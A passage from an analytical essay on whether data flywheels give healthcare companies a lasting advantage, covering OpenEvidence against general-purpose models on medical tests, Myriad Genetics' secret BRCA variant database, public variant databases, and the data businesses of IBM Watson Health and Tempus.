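The physicians' individual ratings were noisy. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although 89% to 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. Averaging over 100 queries removes much of this noise.

The exam may also have compared old versions of the clinical tools with newer general-purpose models, but this doesn't explain the result. Both tools' exam scores are identical to those in the first version of the paper, from December 2025, so the team probably reused answers collected that autumn, while the general-purpose models dated from February 2026 or shortly before. But in the first version, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 96.2% on the exam, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence in September.

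### The objections and the team's answers

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and asked the journal to retract it. One complaint was that the general-purpose models had probably seen the public test questions, with answers, during training. Nadler told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on those questions. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, so Vishwanath's team added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam in 2025.

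The criticism of HealthBench is stronger. OpenAI designed it, and in the first version of the study an OpenAI model was the only grader. After the reviewers objected, the team switched to a majority vote of three models, but these were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same models it was testing. AI graders can score answers very differently from doctors. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5's average score for answers to a set of diagnostic cases was 59%, 15 points lower than the physicians' average. OpenEvidence also complained that one of its answers had lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. One reviewer concluded that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement.

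Those ratings have weaknesses too. The team released its scoring guide and some sample queries, but not the full set, so nobody else can repeat the test. UpToDate called the sample limited and non-reproducible. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who thinks overall ratings favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence's low mark for clarity fits that explanation. Clear answers help busy doctors, but a company can make its tool's answers clearer without improving the tool's medical knowledge.

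The team had to type every question into the clinical tools' web pages because neither company offered it an API, which would have let software send the questions automatically. It queried the general-purpose models through APIs. Hidden instructions or length limits on the web pages could have affected the answers. The team acknowledged this limitation and said the companies had left it no better option.

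OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked to use its API for their own medical AI product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the hospital's and the journal's rules. The paper's first version lists his consulting work for Google, whose model came first in two of the three stages. A conflict could have influenced which queries the team chose, but it is less likely to have influenced the ratings, because the 12 physicians didn't know which tool had produced each answer.

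### A comparison that OpenEvidence helped to run

Three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, and they posted their results less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers without the systems' names and chose the better one on five measures.

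The main result is each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and rated the rest about equal. The table shows how OpenEvidence's margin changed with the questions and the raters.

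| Comparison | Accuracy | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis (answers without citations) | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Answers shown with citations | 35.7 | 59.3 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 46.7 |
| Raters without an account | 22.6 | 44.3 |
| Questions from HealthBench | 14.1 | 27.6 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | 9.6 | 19.0 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the work more fully than they can check the *Nature Medicine* study. The result held among physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence,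 so loyalty to the product is unlikely to explain it.

A bigger problem is that general-purpose models won when Vishwanath's team used questions that clinicians had put to GPT, and OpenEvidence won when Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Doctors may send each tool the questions it handles well, and a company naturally tunes its product to the questions it gets. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short and those in the later study were far longer. However, the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are all single sentences.

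Both studies used HealthBench, but with opposite results for OpenEvidence. It finished far behind when AI models graded its answers against a list of criteria, but came first when specialists compared two answers at a time. The later study also tested newer systems, so the grading method may not explain the whole reversal.

If OpenEvidence's advantage on its own users' questions is real, it is the best sign so far that usage data helps. But Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They gave the general-purpose models web search but few special instructions, and they say better instructions might improve those models' answers. A rival could write such instructions without OpenEvidence's millions of questions.

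### A safety test with four clinical tools

A third group, a research network called ARISE that includes Stanford doctors, tested for dangerous advice. It built its test, NOHARM, from more than 1,000 questions from real consultations with specialists. Palmer reports that four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. The most common error was leaving out a critical recommendation. The results don't include UpToDate Expert AI.

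This result clearly favours specialised products, and the researchers had no stake in them. But the four clinical tools, made by OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, did not differ significantly from one another. OpenEvidence claims to be the dominant AI tool for doctors. If its larger supply of questions made its answers much safer, it should have beaten the other three. The test could have missed a small advantage, but the companies' shared approach of basing answers on medical sources seems to matter more than how many doctors use each product.

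### Why broad training can match a specialised product

In 2023, OpenEvidence's founders co-wrote a paper arguing that small models specialised in medicine could beat much larger general ones, according to Contrary Research. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then. Much of what doctors look up is in public text, which the developers of general-purpose models can also train on. Text on any subject can also help a model learn to interpret a question, weigh conflicting studies and write a clear answer. Ghassemi told Spichak that once general models are large enough to take in data from a specialty, they often outperform smaller models built for it.

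General-purpose models can also use retrieval through web search, which both teams turned on. One of the journal's reviewers added that large AI companies update their models more often, which gives them an advantage in any comparison made soon after a release.

The clinical companies can catch up on the exams as well. In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported that its new Darwin model had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The largest gap was about six questions, so the exam can no longer separate the best systems. Darwin was available only to selected partners at the time, so its score doesn't show how good the answers were that most doctors were getting.

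General-purpose models are weaker on work that depends on patient records. In its reply to the reviewers, the NYU team cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that such models were not clinical enough for running hospital operations. This fits the earlier result that Google's MedGemma estimated patients' risk of future disease much less accurately than RAVEN, a model trained on hospital records. A model can learn how to treat heart failure from a textbook, but textbooks don't contain the information needed to predict which of a hospital's patients will come back next month.

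### What the specialists keep

The specialist tools' clearest advantage is in their sources. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence's widest margin in the main analysis was for source quality, and that margin grew when physicians could see the citations. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, partly because it gives references and is laid out for clinicians. A large AI company could afford to license the same journals, and could do so unless OpenEvidence's contracts are exclusive.

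Competitors may find it harder to win doctors' trust and change their habits. In a separate trial within the ARISE study, some physicians could use any tool they liked, and OpenEvidence (2026) announced that they had chosen its tool more often than all other AI chatbots combined. But many doctors use more than one tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research and education centre, switches easily between OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as drug doses, and a general-purpose model for difficult cases.

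Doctors may adopt these tools for reasons other than better answers. "I don't see the benchmarks really playing a role among doctors," Nadler told Palmer. If he is right, the data flywheel is weak at the step where a better product should lead to more use. Free access, well-known journals and colleagues' recommendations could have produced OpenEvidence's growth even if its answers had never improved.

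OpenEvidence is now moving into hospitals' record systems, which could strengthen its position. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reports that from December 2026 the company offers its product to every US health system with no licence or integration fees. A tool inside the record can take a patient's history into account, and a hospital that has installed it is less likely to leave. OpenEvidence might also learn what happened to the patient after an answer, which is feedback it has lacked. Whether it may keep that information depends on each hospital's contract. According to the investment research firm Sacra, at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles the company uses patients' data for their own care and does not store it.

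### Open-weight models on medical tests

A newcomer doesn't need access to the largest companies' models if an open-weight one is good enough. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on four tasks based on artificial patient records. The closed models from leading companies and the largest open model, with about a trillion parameters, ranked highest overall. The two smallest open models came last. In diagnosis, the best models scored close together, while the smallest open model was far behind at 0.29. None of the ten came near a perfect score on any task, and their rankings roughly followed their general ability. A newcomer could therefore start with a large open model that performs nearly as well as the best closed ones, but running it would take a lot of computing power.

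*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* compared several models' grades of medical answers with physicians' grades on five sets of cases. On three sets, the best closed model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other. Open models' grades were generally further from the physicians' grades. A company checking its product's answers may therefore still have to pay for a closed model or for doctors.

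Medical training can make a small open model competitive on exams. Google reported in 2025 that the 27-billion-parameter text version of MedGemma answered 87.7% of MedQA questions correctly. That is close to what UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence scored in the *Nature Medicine* study, although the question sets were not identical. Anyone could download MedGemma and combine it with a search of freely available literature. That tool would lack the licensed journals, and an exam score would not measure how well it handled doctors' real questions.

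### Whether the large AI companies learn from health conversations

General-purpose developers have far more users than any clinical company. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. In September 2026, OpenEvidence had 1.12 million registered US clinicians, who asked more than 40 million questions in 30 days. The two kinds of data are hard to compare, since nearly all of ChatGPT's users are members of the public. They can describe their symptoms, and some may come back to say whether a treatment worked, but few could spot a wrong dose.

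OpenAI also said that it would not train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. By default, it does not train on business customers' conversations either, and that default would normally cover a hospital's private version of GPT. It can still train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 to let it train on consumers' chats with Claude if they agree, but the change does not apply to commercial customers.

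Under these policies, the companies have promised not to use the conversations most likely to contain expert corrections or detailed health records. A data flywheel from clinical use therefore probably contributed little to their models' strong results on medical questions. The companies can get expert feedback in other ways, such as paying doctors to write and grade test cases. OpenAI worked with physicians to develop HealthBench, and a rival could hire physicians to do the same.

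## Myriad Genetics and the shared database of gene variants

Myriad Genetics, a testing company in Salt Lake City, has a much longer history than OpenEvidence and its rivals, which are too young to show how long a lead built on data can last. Until 2013 Myriad ran almost every commercial US test of two genes linked to cancer, and for roughly the last nine years of that monopoly it kept most of what it learned secret. The business did not use today's AI, but it worked much like a data flywheel because each patient's result could help the company interpret later ones.

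### Two genes and their uncertain variants

The genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 help cells repair damaged DNA. People who inherit a faulty copy of either gene have a 40% to 80% lifetime risk of breast cancer and an 11% to 40% risk of ovarian cancer (Lincoln, Yang and colleagues, *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*, 2017). About one in 250 people of European descent has a faulty copy. Researchers identified BRCA1 in 1994 and BRCA2 in 1995, and doctors were using tests for both by 1996 (Cline, Liao and colleagues, *BRCA Challenge*, 2018).

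A genetic test compares a patient's genes with a reference sequence and lists the differences, known as variants. Most are harmless, but some are clearly harmful, such as a small deletion that garbles the rest of the gene's instructions. The hard cases are often missense variants, which replace one amino acid in the protein with another and may or may not stop the protein working. If the evidence doesn't show whether a variant is harmful, the laboratory reports it as a variant of uncertain significance. Carriers of a known harmful BRCA2 variant can have extra MRI scans, preventive surgery and targeted cancer drugs, but according to *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification*, an uncertain variant doesn't qualify a patient for any of these.

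Testing relatives can help settle the question. A parent who has a variant passes it to each child with a probability of one half. Suppose a woman with breast cancer has an uncertain variant, and her sister, who also has breast cancer, carries it too. The sister had a 50% chance of carrying the variant if it is harmless, but was certain to carry it if it caused both cancers. Evidence from one family therefore favours the harmful explanation by only 2 to 1. But evidence from separate families multiplies, so ten such families favour it by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Real calculations give each family less weight, because one of the sisters may have developed cancer for another reason.

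A laboratory learns almost nothing from one of these ten families, but it can classify the variant once it has seen all ten, and an eleventh adds little. Learning about a single variant therefore follows the S-shaped curve in Hagiu and Wright's model. Some variants need even more families. Moghadasi and Michailidou (2026), in *Evidence for pathogenicity of BRCA2 c.8351G>A p.(Arg2784Gln)*, used 29 families from an international consortium to study one variant that had long been uncertain.

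### How Myriad built its database and closed it

Scientists at Myriad helped discover both genes. The company patented them and bought other groups' patent rights. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) report in *Sorry you asked?* that by 1998 Myriad had driven its commercial competitors out of the US market with warning letters and two lawsuits, both of which it settled. Almost all US samples then went to Myriad. By 2012 it had payment agreements with 2,500 insurers and other payers, and nearly a million patients had taken the test, by the company's own count.

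Myriad offered free tests to the relatives of patients with uncertain variants, which not every laboratory did. It also developed an algorithm called Pheno, which Mundt, McGreevy and colleagues describe in *Myriad’s Multidisciplinary Approach and Consistent Investment in Variant Classification*, a company white paper from May 2025. Pheno compares the personal and family cancer histories of everyone known to carry a variant with those of people who have a known harmful variant and people who have none. The software automatically adds each new carrier to the comparison and alerts staff once the result is statistically significant.

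This is across-user learning, and it improved the product. Myriad tested 1.45 million people from 2006 to 2016 and issued 59,955 amended reports (The Cancer Letter, *Myriad’s Variant Reclassification Study published in JAMA*). Over those ten years it reclassified 25% of the uncertain variants it had reported (Myriad Genetics, *Myriad Announces Publication of Variant Reclassification Study*, 2018). The other three-quarters of those variants remained unresolved, even though Myriad had nearly all the patients in the country for most of the period.

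At first Myriad shared its findings. Its last major deposit in the main public database of BRCA variants was in November 2004, according to *The next controversy in genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues, 2012). Company officials told Cook-Deegan that the deposits had stopped because of trouble matching data formats, and that keeping the data as a trade secret became deliberate policy after 2005. Lincoln and colleagues date the end of sharing to 2006. Researchers with access to Myriad's records up to that year studied 1,433 uncertain variants but published the identity of only the 118 they could classify. Myriad could still consult the public databases without giving other laboratories access to its own.

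On June 13, 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a DNA sequence found in nature. An appeals court had already struck down Myriad's broad claims on methods of testing. Neither ruling affected the database. "Databases and trade secrets don't expire like patents do," Cook-Deegan said in *Our Shared Code*, a 2013 article. He and his colleagues had warned in 2012 that the database could extend Myriad's monopoly indefinitely.

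### How far ahead Myriad was

The usual measure of Myriad's lead is the share of patients who receive an uncertain result. In 2012 Myriad told the US patent office that 3% of its patients received one, compared with 20% at most European laboratories. Cook-Deegan and colleagues traced the comparison to a market research report. They thought Myriad's database was probably the main reason for the gap, but nobody had compared the laboratories directly by sending the same patients' samples to both Myriad and a European laboratory.

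Published rates vary greatly, mostly because they measure different things. The table adds figures from Mundt and colleagues, Myriad Genetics' earlier paper *Driving Down the Rate of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (2020), and ClinVar Miner, a University of Utah tool for searching the public database ClinVar.

| Share uncertain | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | BRCA tests at Myriad, by 2012 | Cook-Deegan and colleagues |
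| 20% | BRCA tests at most European laboratories, by 2012 | Cook-Deegan and colleagues |
| 0.3% | Myriad reports with an uncertain BRCA1 variant, 2023 | Mundt and colleagues |
| 0.7% | Myriad reports with an uncertain BRCA2 variant, 2023 | Mundt and colleagues |
| 37.1% | Myriad's 35-gene test, all genes combined, 2020 | Myriad Genetics |
| 49% | Distinct BRCA2 variants in one ClinVar listing, 2024 | ClinVar Miner |

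A test of more genes finds more uncertain variants, so a laboratory's rate of uncertain results rises when it adds genes, even if it interprets each gene as well as before. Counting variants instead of patients also raises the rate, because most uncertain variants are very rare and few patients have any one of them. The rate also depends on patients' ancestry, since laboratories know less about variants from populations they have seldom tested. A laboratory can also lower its rate by accepting weaker evidence that a variant is harmless.

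Myriad Genetics (2022) tried a more direct comparison, using variants that other laboratories had reported as uncertain in one surgeon's patients. It started with 212 variants and dropped 42 because they had never appeared in Myriad's own patients, which removed the cases Myriad was least likely to be able to classify. The comparison also left out variants that Myriad considered uncertain but a competitor did not.

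Lincoln and colleagues put a rough upper limit on how much the database could matter. Fewer than 7% of their patients had a rare variant of a kind that needs extra evidence to interpret, mainly missense variants and changes near the points where cells splice genetic messages. A laboratory that could classify none of these would therefore give an uncertain result to about 7% of patients, well below the 20% quoted for Europe. Part of the European figure may reflect common variants that laboratories could not yet recognise as harmless, because there were no large databases of healthy people's genes.

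Myriad's rates have also levelled off. Its BRCA1 rate was 0.3% in both 2019 and 2023, and its BRCA2 rate fell from 0.9% to 0.7%. The rate rose in some less familiar genes, for example from 4.5% to 6.1% in AXIN2.

### Competitors pool what they know

When other companies began BRCA testing in 2013, they had a common interest in catching up with Myriad, and most shared their classifications. They used two main databases. The US National Institutes of Health runs ClinVar, which covers all human genes and had its first full public release in April 2013. Laboratories submit each variant with their classification and any evidence they wish to include. ClinVar publishes conflicting classifications without resolving them. An international alliance of genomics researchers started BRCA Exchange, which combines ClinVar with other public sources, merges duplicate entries and displays the classifications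 of an expert panel.

Doctors and patients also contributed the reports they had received from Myriad, through the Sharing Clinical Reports Project. Anyone could then see how the company had classified the variants in those reports, but not the family histories behind its decisions. Hagiu and Wright's point that rivals can copy what they can see applies here, because a company that sells test results has to reveal its conclusions to its customers.

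Both databases grew quickly:

| Database | Early size | Later size |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA Exchange | 11,923 variants (October 2016) | 72,467 variants (March 2024) |
| ClinVar | 1 million submissions (December 2019) | 6.9 million submissions (July 2026) |

The BRCA Exchange figures come from a 2024 article by Cook-Deegan and colleagues, who note that BRCA Exchange's first release held fewer variants than Myriad did. The early ClinVar figure is from NCBI's *ClinVar Celebrates 1 Million Submissions* (2019). By 2026, ClinVar had 3,441 submitters in 97 countries.

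Further testing also uncovers new variants, so a larger database doesn't automatically give more patients an answer. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* followed 24 genes in ClinVar from March 2022 to March 2024. The number of variants rose by 52%, but the share classified as uncertain fell only from 77.4% to 77.1%. The number of variants with a settled classification still grew by more than 10,000.

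Public data resolved some older cases. *BRCA1 Norway* reviewed 45 BRCA1 variants that laboratories had reported as uncertain some years earlier and moved 12 of them to "likely benign". It gives open databases, including those of healthy adults, as the most likely reason for such changes. A variant that is fairly common in healthy people is unlikely to cause a serious disease, and Myriad's archive of cancer families had no particular advantage for that kind of evidence.

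Experts still have to settle disagreements over how variants are classified, and ClinGen, a US-funded programme, appoints panels to do this. Its BRCA panel is working through 223 variants with conflicting classifications in ClinVar and another 217 that people have asked it about. The panel had resolved 142 conflicting or uncertain variants by March 2026, according to *Application of variant curation expert panel specifications resolves uncertainty* (Hadler, Parsons and Spurdle, 2026). More than 2,700 people from 76 countries contribute to ClinGen, but its main grants run only through 2026, according to *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* (Riggs, 2026). Unlike Myriad's database, which is funded by test sales, the public alternative depends on government budgets.

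### How often laboratories now agree

Lincoln and colleagues compared laboratories' classifications of 2,006 BRCA variants in ClinVar, using data from May 2016, about three years after the ruling. The laboratories agreed on 98.5% of them. The 30 disputed variants were all rare, so the researchers estimated that 99.7% of patients would get the same result from any of the laboratories. About half of the disputes apparently came from outdated entries or submission errors.

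The comparison included Myriad's classifications, taken from reports its customers had shared. Other laboratories might have copied these, so the researchers checked the dates. Classifications made before Myriad's entry appeared matched it 99.4% of the time and later ones 99.1%, so competitors had evidently reached the same conclusions on their own.

But Lincoln and colleagues counted only disagreements that would change a patient's treatment. If Myriad called a variant harmless and a competitor called it uncertain, that counted as agreement, because neither result would justify surgery. The study therefore shows that competitors had caught up in recognising harmful variants, but not whether they gave as few uncertain results as Myriad, which was the advantage Myriad claimed. Four of the nine authors worked at Invitae, one of those competitors, and four more at the University of California,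 Santa Cruz, the home of BRCA Exchange.

Agreement was lower for other genes. GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2018) describes four laboratories that agreed on 88% of more than 6,000 variants. They discussed 232 of their disagreements over several months and settled all but 33. They needed a shared database to find out which patients were getting conflicting advice.

Myriad was not submitting to ClinVar at the time of Lincoln and colleagues' study, but it later began sharing at least some of its classifications there. By April 2024, ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page listed 15,099 submissions, including 1,549 for APC, a gene linked to colon cancer. Only 119 were for BRCA1 and 185 for BRCA2, the two genes on which Myriad's private archive was most valuable. Mundt and colleagues report that Myriad now submits every quarter, including all newly found variants that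 affect treatment and all reclassified ones. They count more than 20,000 cancer-related classifications for 2023 and 2024, so the BRCA totals may have grown since. A classification also contains much less information than the family histories used to reach it.

### What patents, data, contracts and brand each contributed

The Supreme Court's ruling comes close to a natural experiment, because it removed Myriad's key patents but left its secret database in place. By noon that day, two companies, Ambry and Gene by Gene, had said they would sell BRCA tests. Myriad sued several competitors that July over its remaining patents, but by February 2015 all the cases had ended in dismissal or settlement. By May 2022, 24 companies sold tests for the two genes alone, and 43 sold wider tests for inherited breast and gynaecological cancers.

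None of the new competitors had Myriad's data when they entered the market, so the data alone could not keep them out as the patents had. Better technology might eventually have weakened even the patents. The cost of sequencing a whole genome fell about 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015, which made it natural to test many genes at once. "We were going to do it anyway," one laboratory's medical director told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, though the director expected an expensive legal fight.

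The move to testing many genes at once also made Myriad's archive less important. The company had spent 15 years collecting data on families with BRCA variants, but the 25-gene test it launched in 2013 covered many genes for which it had no comparable data.

The effect of Myriad's data is harder to separate from the effects of its contracts and reputation. In 2012 Cook-Deegan and colleagues listed an efficient laboratory, agreements with payers, a trained sales force and a brand that Myriad had advertised directly to the public. They expected these advantages to survive any change in patents or access to data. A doctor who kept ordering from Myriad after 2013 may have wanted fewer uncertain results, or may just have had its order forms in the office. The number of competitors doesn't show how many patients they took from Myriad, so it doesn't indicate which advantage mattered more. *Myriad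 After Myriad* reports that the company itself said it would rely less on patents and more on its database as it expanded in Europe.

Prices are also a poor guide, because the payment system changed at almost the same time as Myriad's monopoly ended. During the monopoly, Myriad had raised the price of full BRCA testing from $2,400 in 1998 to around $4,100, even as sequencing became far cheaper. Until the end of 2012, insurers and Medicare paid by the number of DNA segments a laboratory analysed, and Myriad billed for more than 80. From January 2013 they paid according to the gene or disease, mostly at rates that Medicare set and private insurers used as a benchmark. Any later fall in Myriad's revenue per test could come from the new rates, competition or both. Paying this way also gives a laboratory little chance to charge more for producing fewer uncertain results.

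Myriad may still be ahead at interpreting rare variants, more than 20 years after it stopped sharing its variant data. Mundt and colleagues say that 60% of its reclassifications rely on tools it developed, and that scientists at other laboratories call to ask about its classifications. But such a lead affects few patients. For most people who take a BRCA test, several companies have been able to give the same answer since at least 2016.

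### Laboratory experiments and AI predictors

Researchers can now also study variants that have not yet been found in any patient. In saturation genome editing, they take cells that need a gene to survive and make nearly every possible single-letter change in part of that gene, each in different cells. After some days they sequence the surviving cells, and the variants that have become scarce are the ones that stopped the gene working.

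Two teams published large experiments of this kind on BRCA2 in 2025. Both covered the part of the gene that codes for the protein's DNA-binding region, where ClinVar has many uncertain variants. According to *Updated analysis of pathogenic variants in BRCA1/BRCA2 among the general Japanese population*, Huang and colleagues used human cells and Sahu and colleagues used mouse stem cells. *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing* then applied experimental scores to 88 uncertain variants found among 15,092 breast cancer patients. The scores classified 15 as harmful and 66 as harmless, leaving seven unresolved. Patients with the variants classified as harmful had more cancer in their families, which suggests that the scores reflect real risk.

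*Analysis of more than 400000 women provides case control evidence* (2025) pooled genetic data to find which BRCA variants were more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it. Even at this scale, the data included only 23.4% of the uncertain BRCA variants in ClinVar. It gave evidence on 787 unclassified variants, and for 589 of them the evidence was strong enough to change the classification. Patient data on rare variants accumulates slowly because few people carry them, but an experiment can test a variant without waiting for more patients.

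The same method works for genes on which no company has a large archive. In *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS*, Woo, Casadei and colleagues (2025) tested 8,818 single-letter changes in a breast cancer gene where 98% of missense variants were still uncertain. *Saturation Genome Editing reveals the functional impact of RAD51D and XRCC2 variants* (Casadei, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.994 and 1.000 for separating known harmful variants from known harmless ones in two related genes. Those tests can use only variants that someone has already classified, so accuracy on the rest could be lower.

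AI predictors are even cheaper. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense estimate whether a missense variant is harmful from patterns in protein sequences and structures. They don't need records from families with cancer, so they can score a variant the first time a laboratory finds it. For BRCA genes, though, they cannot yet fully replace other evidence. *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing* reports that computer predictions, population frequencies and comparisons between species often give too little evidence or contradict one another. Under the ClinGen guidelines, experts weigh predictions alongside experiments and clinical data.

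Experiments can contradict each other too. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2* that the two large BRCA2 studies gave opposite results for 1,052 of the 6,208 variants they had in common, or 16.9%. Cell survival in a dish is also an imperfect guide to a woman's risk of cancer, especially for variants that raise the risk only moderately. To judge between the two experiments, Shin and colleagues used 24 years of patient records from a single hospital, so they could get evidence that experiments can't supply without Myriad's archive.

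## IBM Watson Health and Tempus as businesses built on patient data

Myriad kept its archive to itself and earned money from tests. IBM and Tempus tried to earn money from patient data more directly. IBM bought companies that already held data, while Tempus runs laboratories that produce it and licenses the records to drug companies. Their results show what buyers will pay for patient data and for AI trained on it.

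### IBM's four purchases

In April 2015 IBM set up a health division around Watson, the question-answering system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* four years earlier. In less than a year it agreed to spend billions of dollars on four companies.

| Company | Agreed | Business | Data it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorys | April 2015 | Analysing health systems' records | Diagnoses, test results and treatments from its customers' EHRs |
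| Phytel | April 2015 | Finding patients who were due for care and contacting them | Records from doctors' practices |
| Merge Healthcare | August 2015 | Software for storing and viewing medical images | A route to the scans hospitals kept in its systems |
| Truven Health Analytics | February 2016 | Analysing costs and quality for employers, insurers and hospitals | Insurance claims, including the MarketScan research database |

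IBM said it would combine the data on one cloud platform. Watson would then help doctors choose treatments, help health systems find patients at risk, and learn to read scans. IBM seemed to have skipped the years of collecting data, which are the slowest part of a data flywheel.

### Why the data did not improve Watson

Much of the data IBM bought was created for billing. An insurance claim shows that a patient with lung cancer had chemotherapy, but usually not how far the tumour had spread, which mutations it carried or whether it shrank. Researchers can use claims to study costs and prescribing, but a model can't learn from them which treatment works best. Billing codes had caused similar problems for Epic's first sepsis model. The Explorys records had more clinical detail but covered only some of the same patients. Merge's customers controlled their own scans, so IBM needed their permission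 to train models on them.

IBM's best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, did not depend on these collections. IBM began developing it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in 2012. Doctors there taught the system which treatment they would choose for a given patient, and many of the patients were invented. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that the system had been trained on small numbers of these "synthetic" cases and that customers had complained about unsafe or incorrect advice. The hospital replied that the example of unsafe advice had come up in testing and had not affected a real patient. Inventing cases lets doctors cover combinations of patient characteristics they rarely see, but such cases reflect only what the doctors already believe and include no real outcomes that could prove them wrong.

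This training method also meant that Watson did not improve with use. STAT reported in 2017 that its recommendations came entirely from its human trainers. A hospital in South Korea could use Watson for every cancer patient for a year without changing the advice it gave for later patients.

A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas failed partly because the hospital switched to Epic's record system during the project, and the Watson tool did not work with it. IBM therefore never tested whether its billions of dollars' worth of data could produce better cancer advice. IBM's failure strongly suggests that owning data does little for a product that isn't built to learn from it, though it is only weak evidence against data flywheels in general.

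### The sale that created Merative

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. Neither side disclosed the price. Later that year the business became a separate company, Merative, which took over MarketScan, Merge's imaging software and Micromedex, a drug reference that IBM had acquired with Truven.

Merative continued to license the MarketScan claims data to researchers, much as Truven had before IBM bought it. Customers kept paying for the data throughout, but IBM failed to create an AI product that made it much more valuable.

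### How Tempus collects and licenses its records

Tempus, a Chicago company led by its founder Eric Lefkofsky, tests patients' tumour or blood samples for doctors. Its laboratory reads the DNA to find mutations that may respond to particular drugs. Tempus reports the result to the doctor and links it to the patient's clinical records, such as notes, scans, treatments and outcomes. It then removes identifying details and licenses the linked records to drug companies.

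The records are valuable because they link each patient's mutations, treatment and survival time. Suppose a company is developing a drug for lung tumours with a certain mutation and wants to know how long patients survive on the current treatment. It needs all three facts for the same patients, but an insurer's claims usually lack the mutation, and a laboratory's own files lack the treatment and survival time.

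Tempus's customers used to download records. Increasingly, they rent computing power from the company and train their own models inside its systems, a change Lefkofsky calls a "highly advantageous evolution". This arrangement probably makes the data harder to copy and harder to keep using after a contract ends.

Tempus also has an advantage over IBM in how it pays for data. IBM had to buy its collections, while insurers and other payers cover much of the cost of the tests that produce Tempus's most valuable records. According to *Q2 Earnings 2026* (2026), Tempus received an average of about $1,720 for each cancer test and kept 63% of its testing revenue after direct costs. Unlike the entrant in Hagiu and Wright's model, which sells below cost to gather data, Tempus gathers data from a service that covers its direct costs, though not yet the company's overheads.

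In the same letter to investors, Lefkofsky writes that "the Tempus flywheel is turning" and credits "network effects" with the growth of the collection to more than 50 million patient records. But that growth is a data network effect only if it makes the tests better. Lefkofsky's best example is Tempus Preview, launched in May 2026, which gives preliminary results for a few important biomarkers within about 24 hours after the tissue arrives. The letter contains no comparison with competitors' tests and no measurement of how accuracy has changed as the collection has grown.

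### Revenue from tests and from data

Testing brings in about three-quarters of Tempus's revenue, a share that has barely changed. The figures are in millions of dollars and come from Tempus's results for the third quarter of 2025 and its *Q1 Earnings 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Tests | Data and applications | Share from data and applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 241.8 | 72.8 | 23% |
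| July to September 2025 | 252.9 | 81.3 | 24% |
| January to March 2026 | 261.1 | 87.0 | 25% |
| April to June 2026 | 289.3 | 93.2 | 24% |

The data business has a higher gross margin, at 70%, but it supplies only about a quarter of gross profit.

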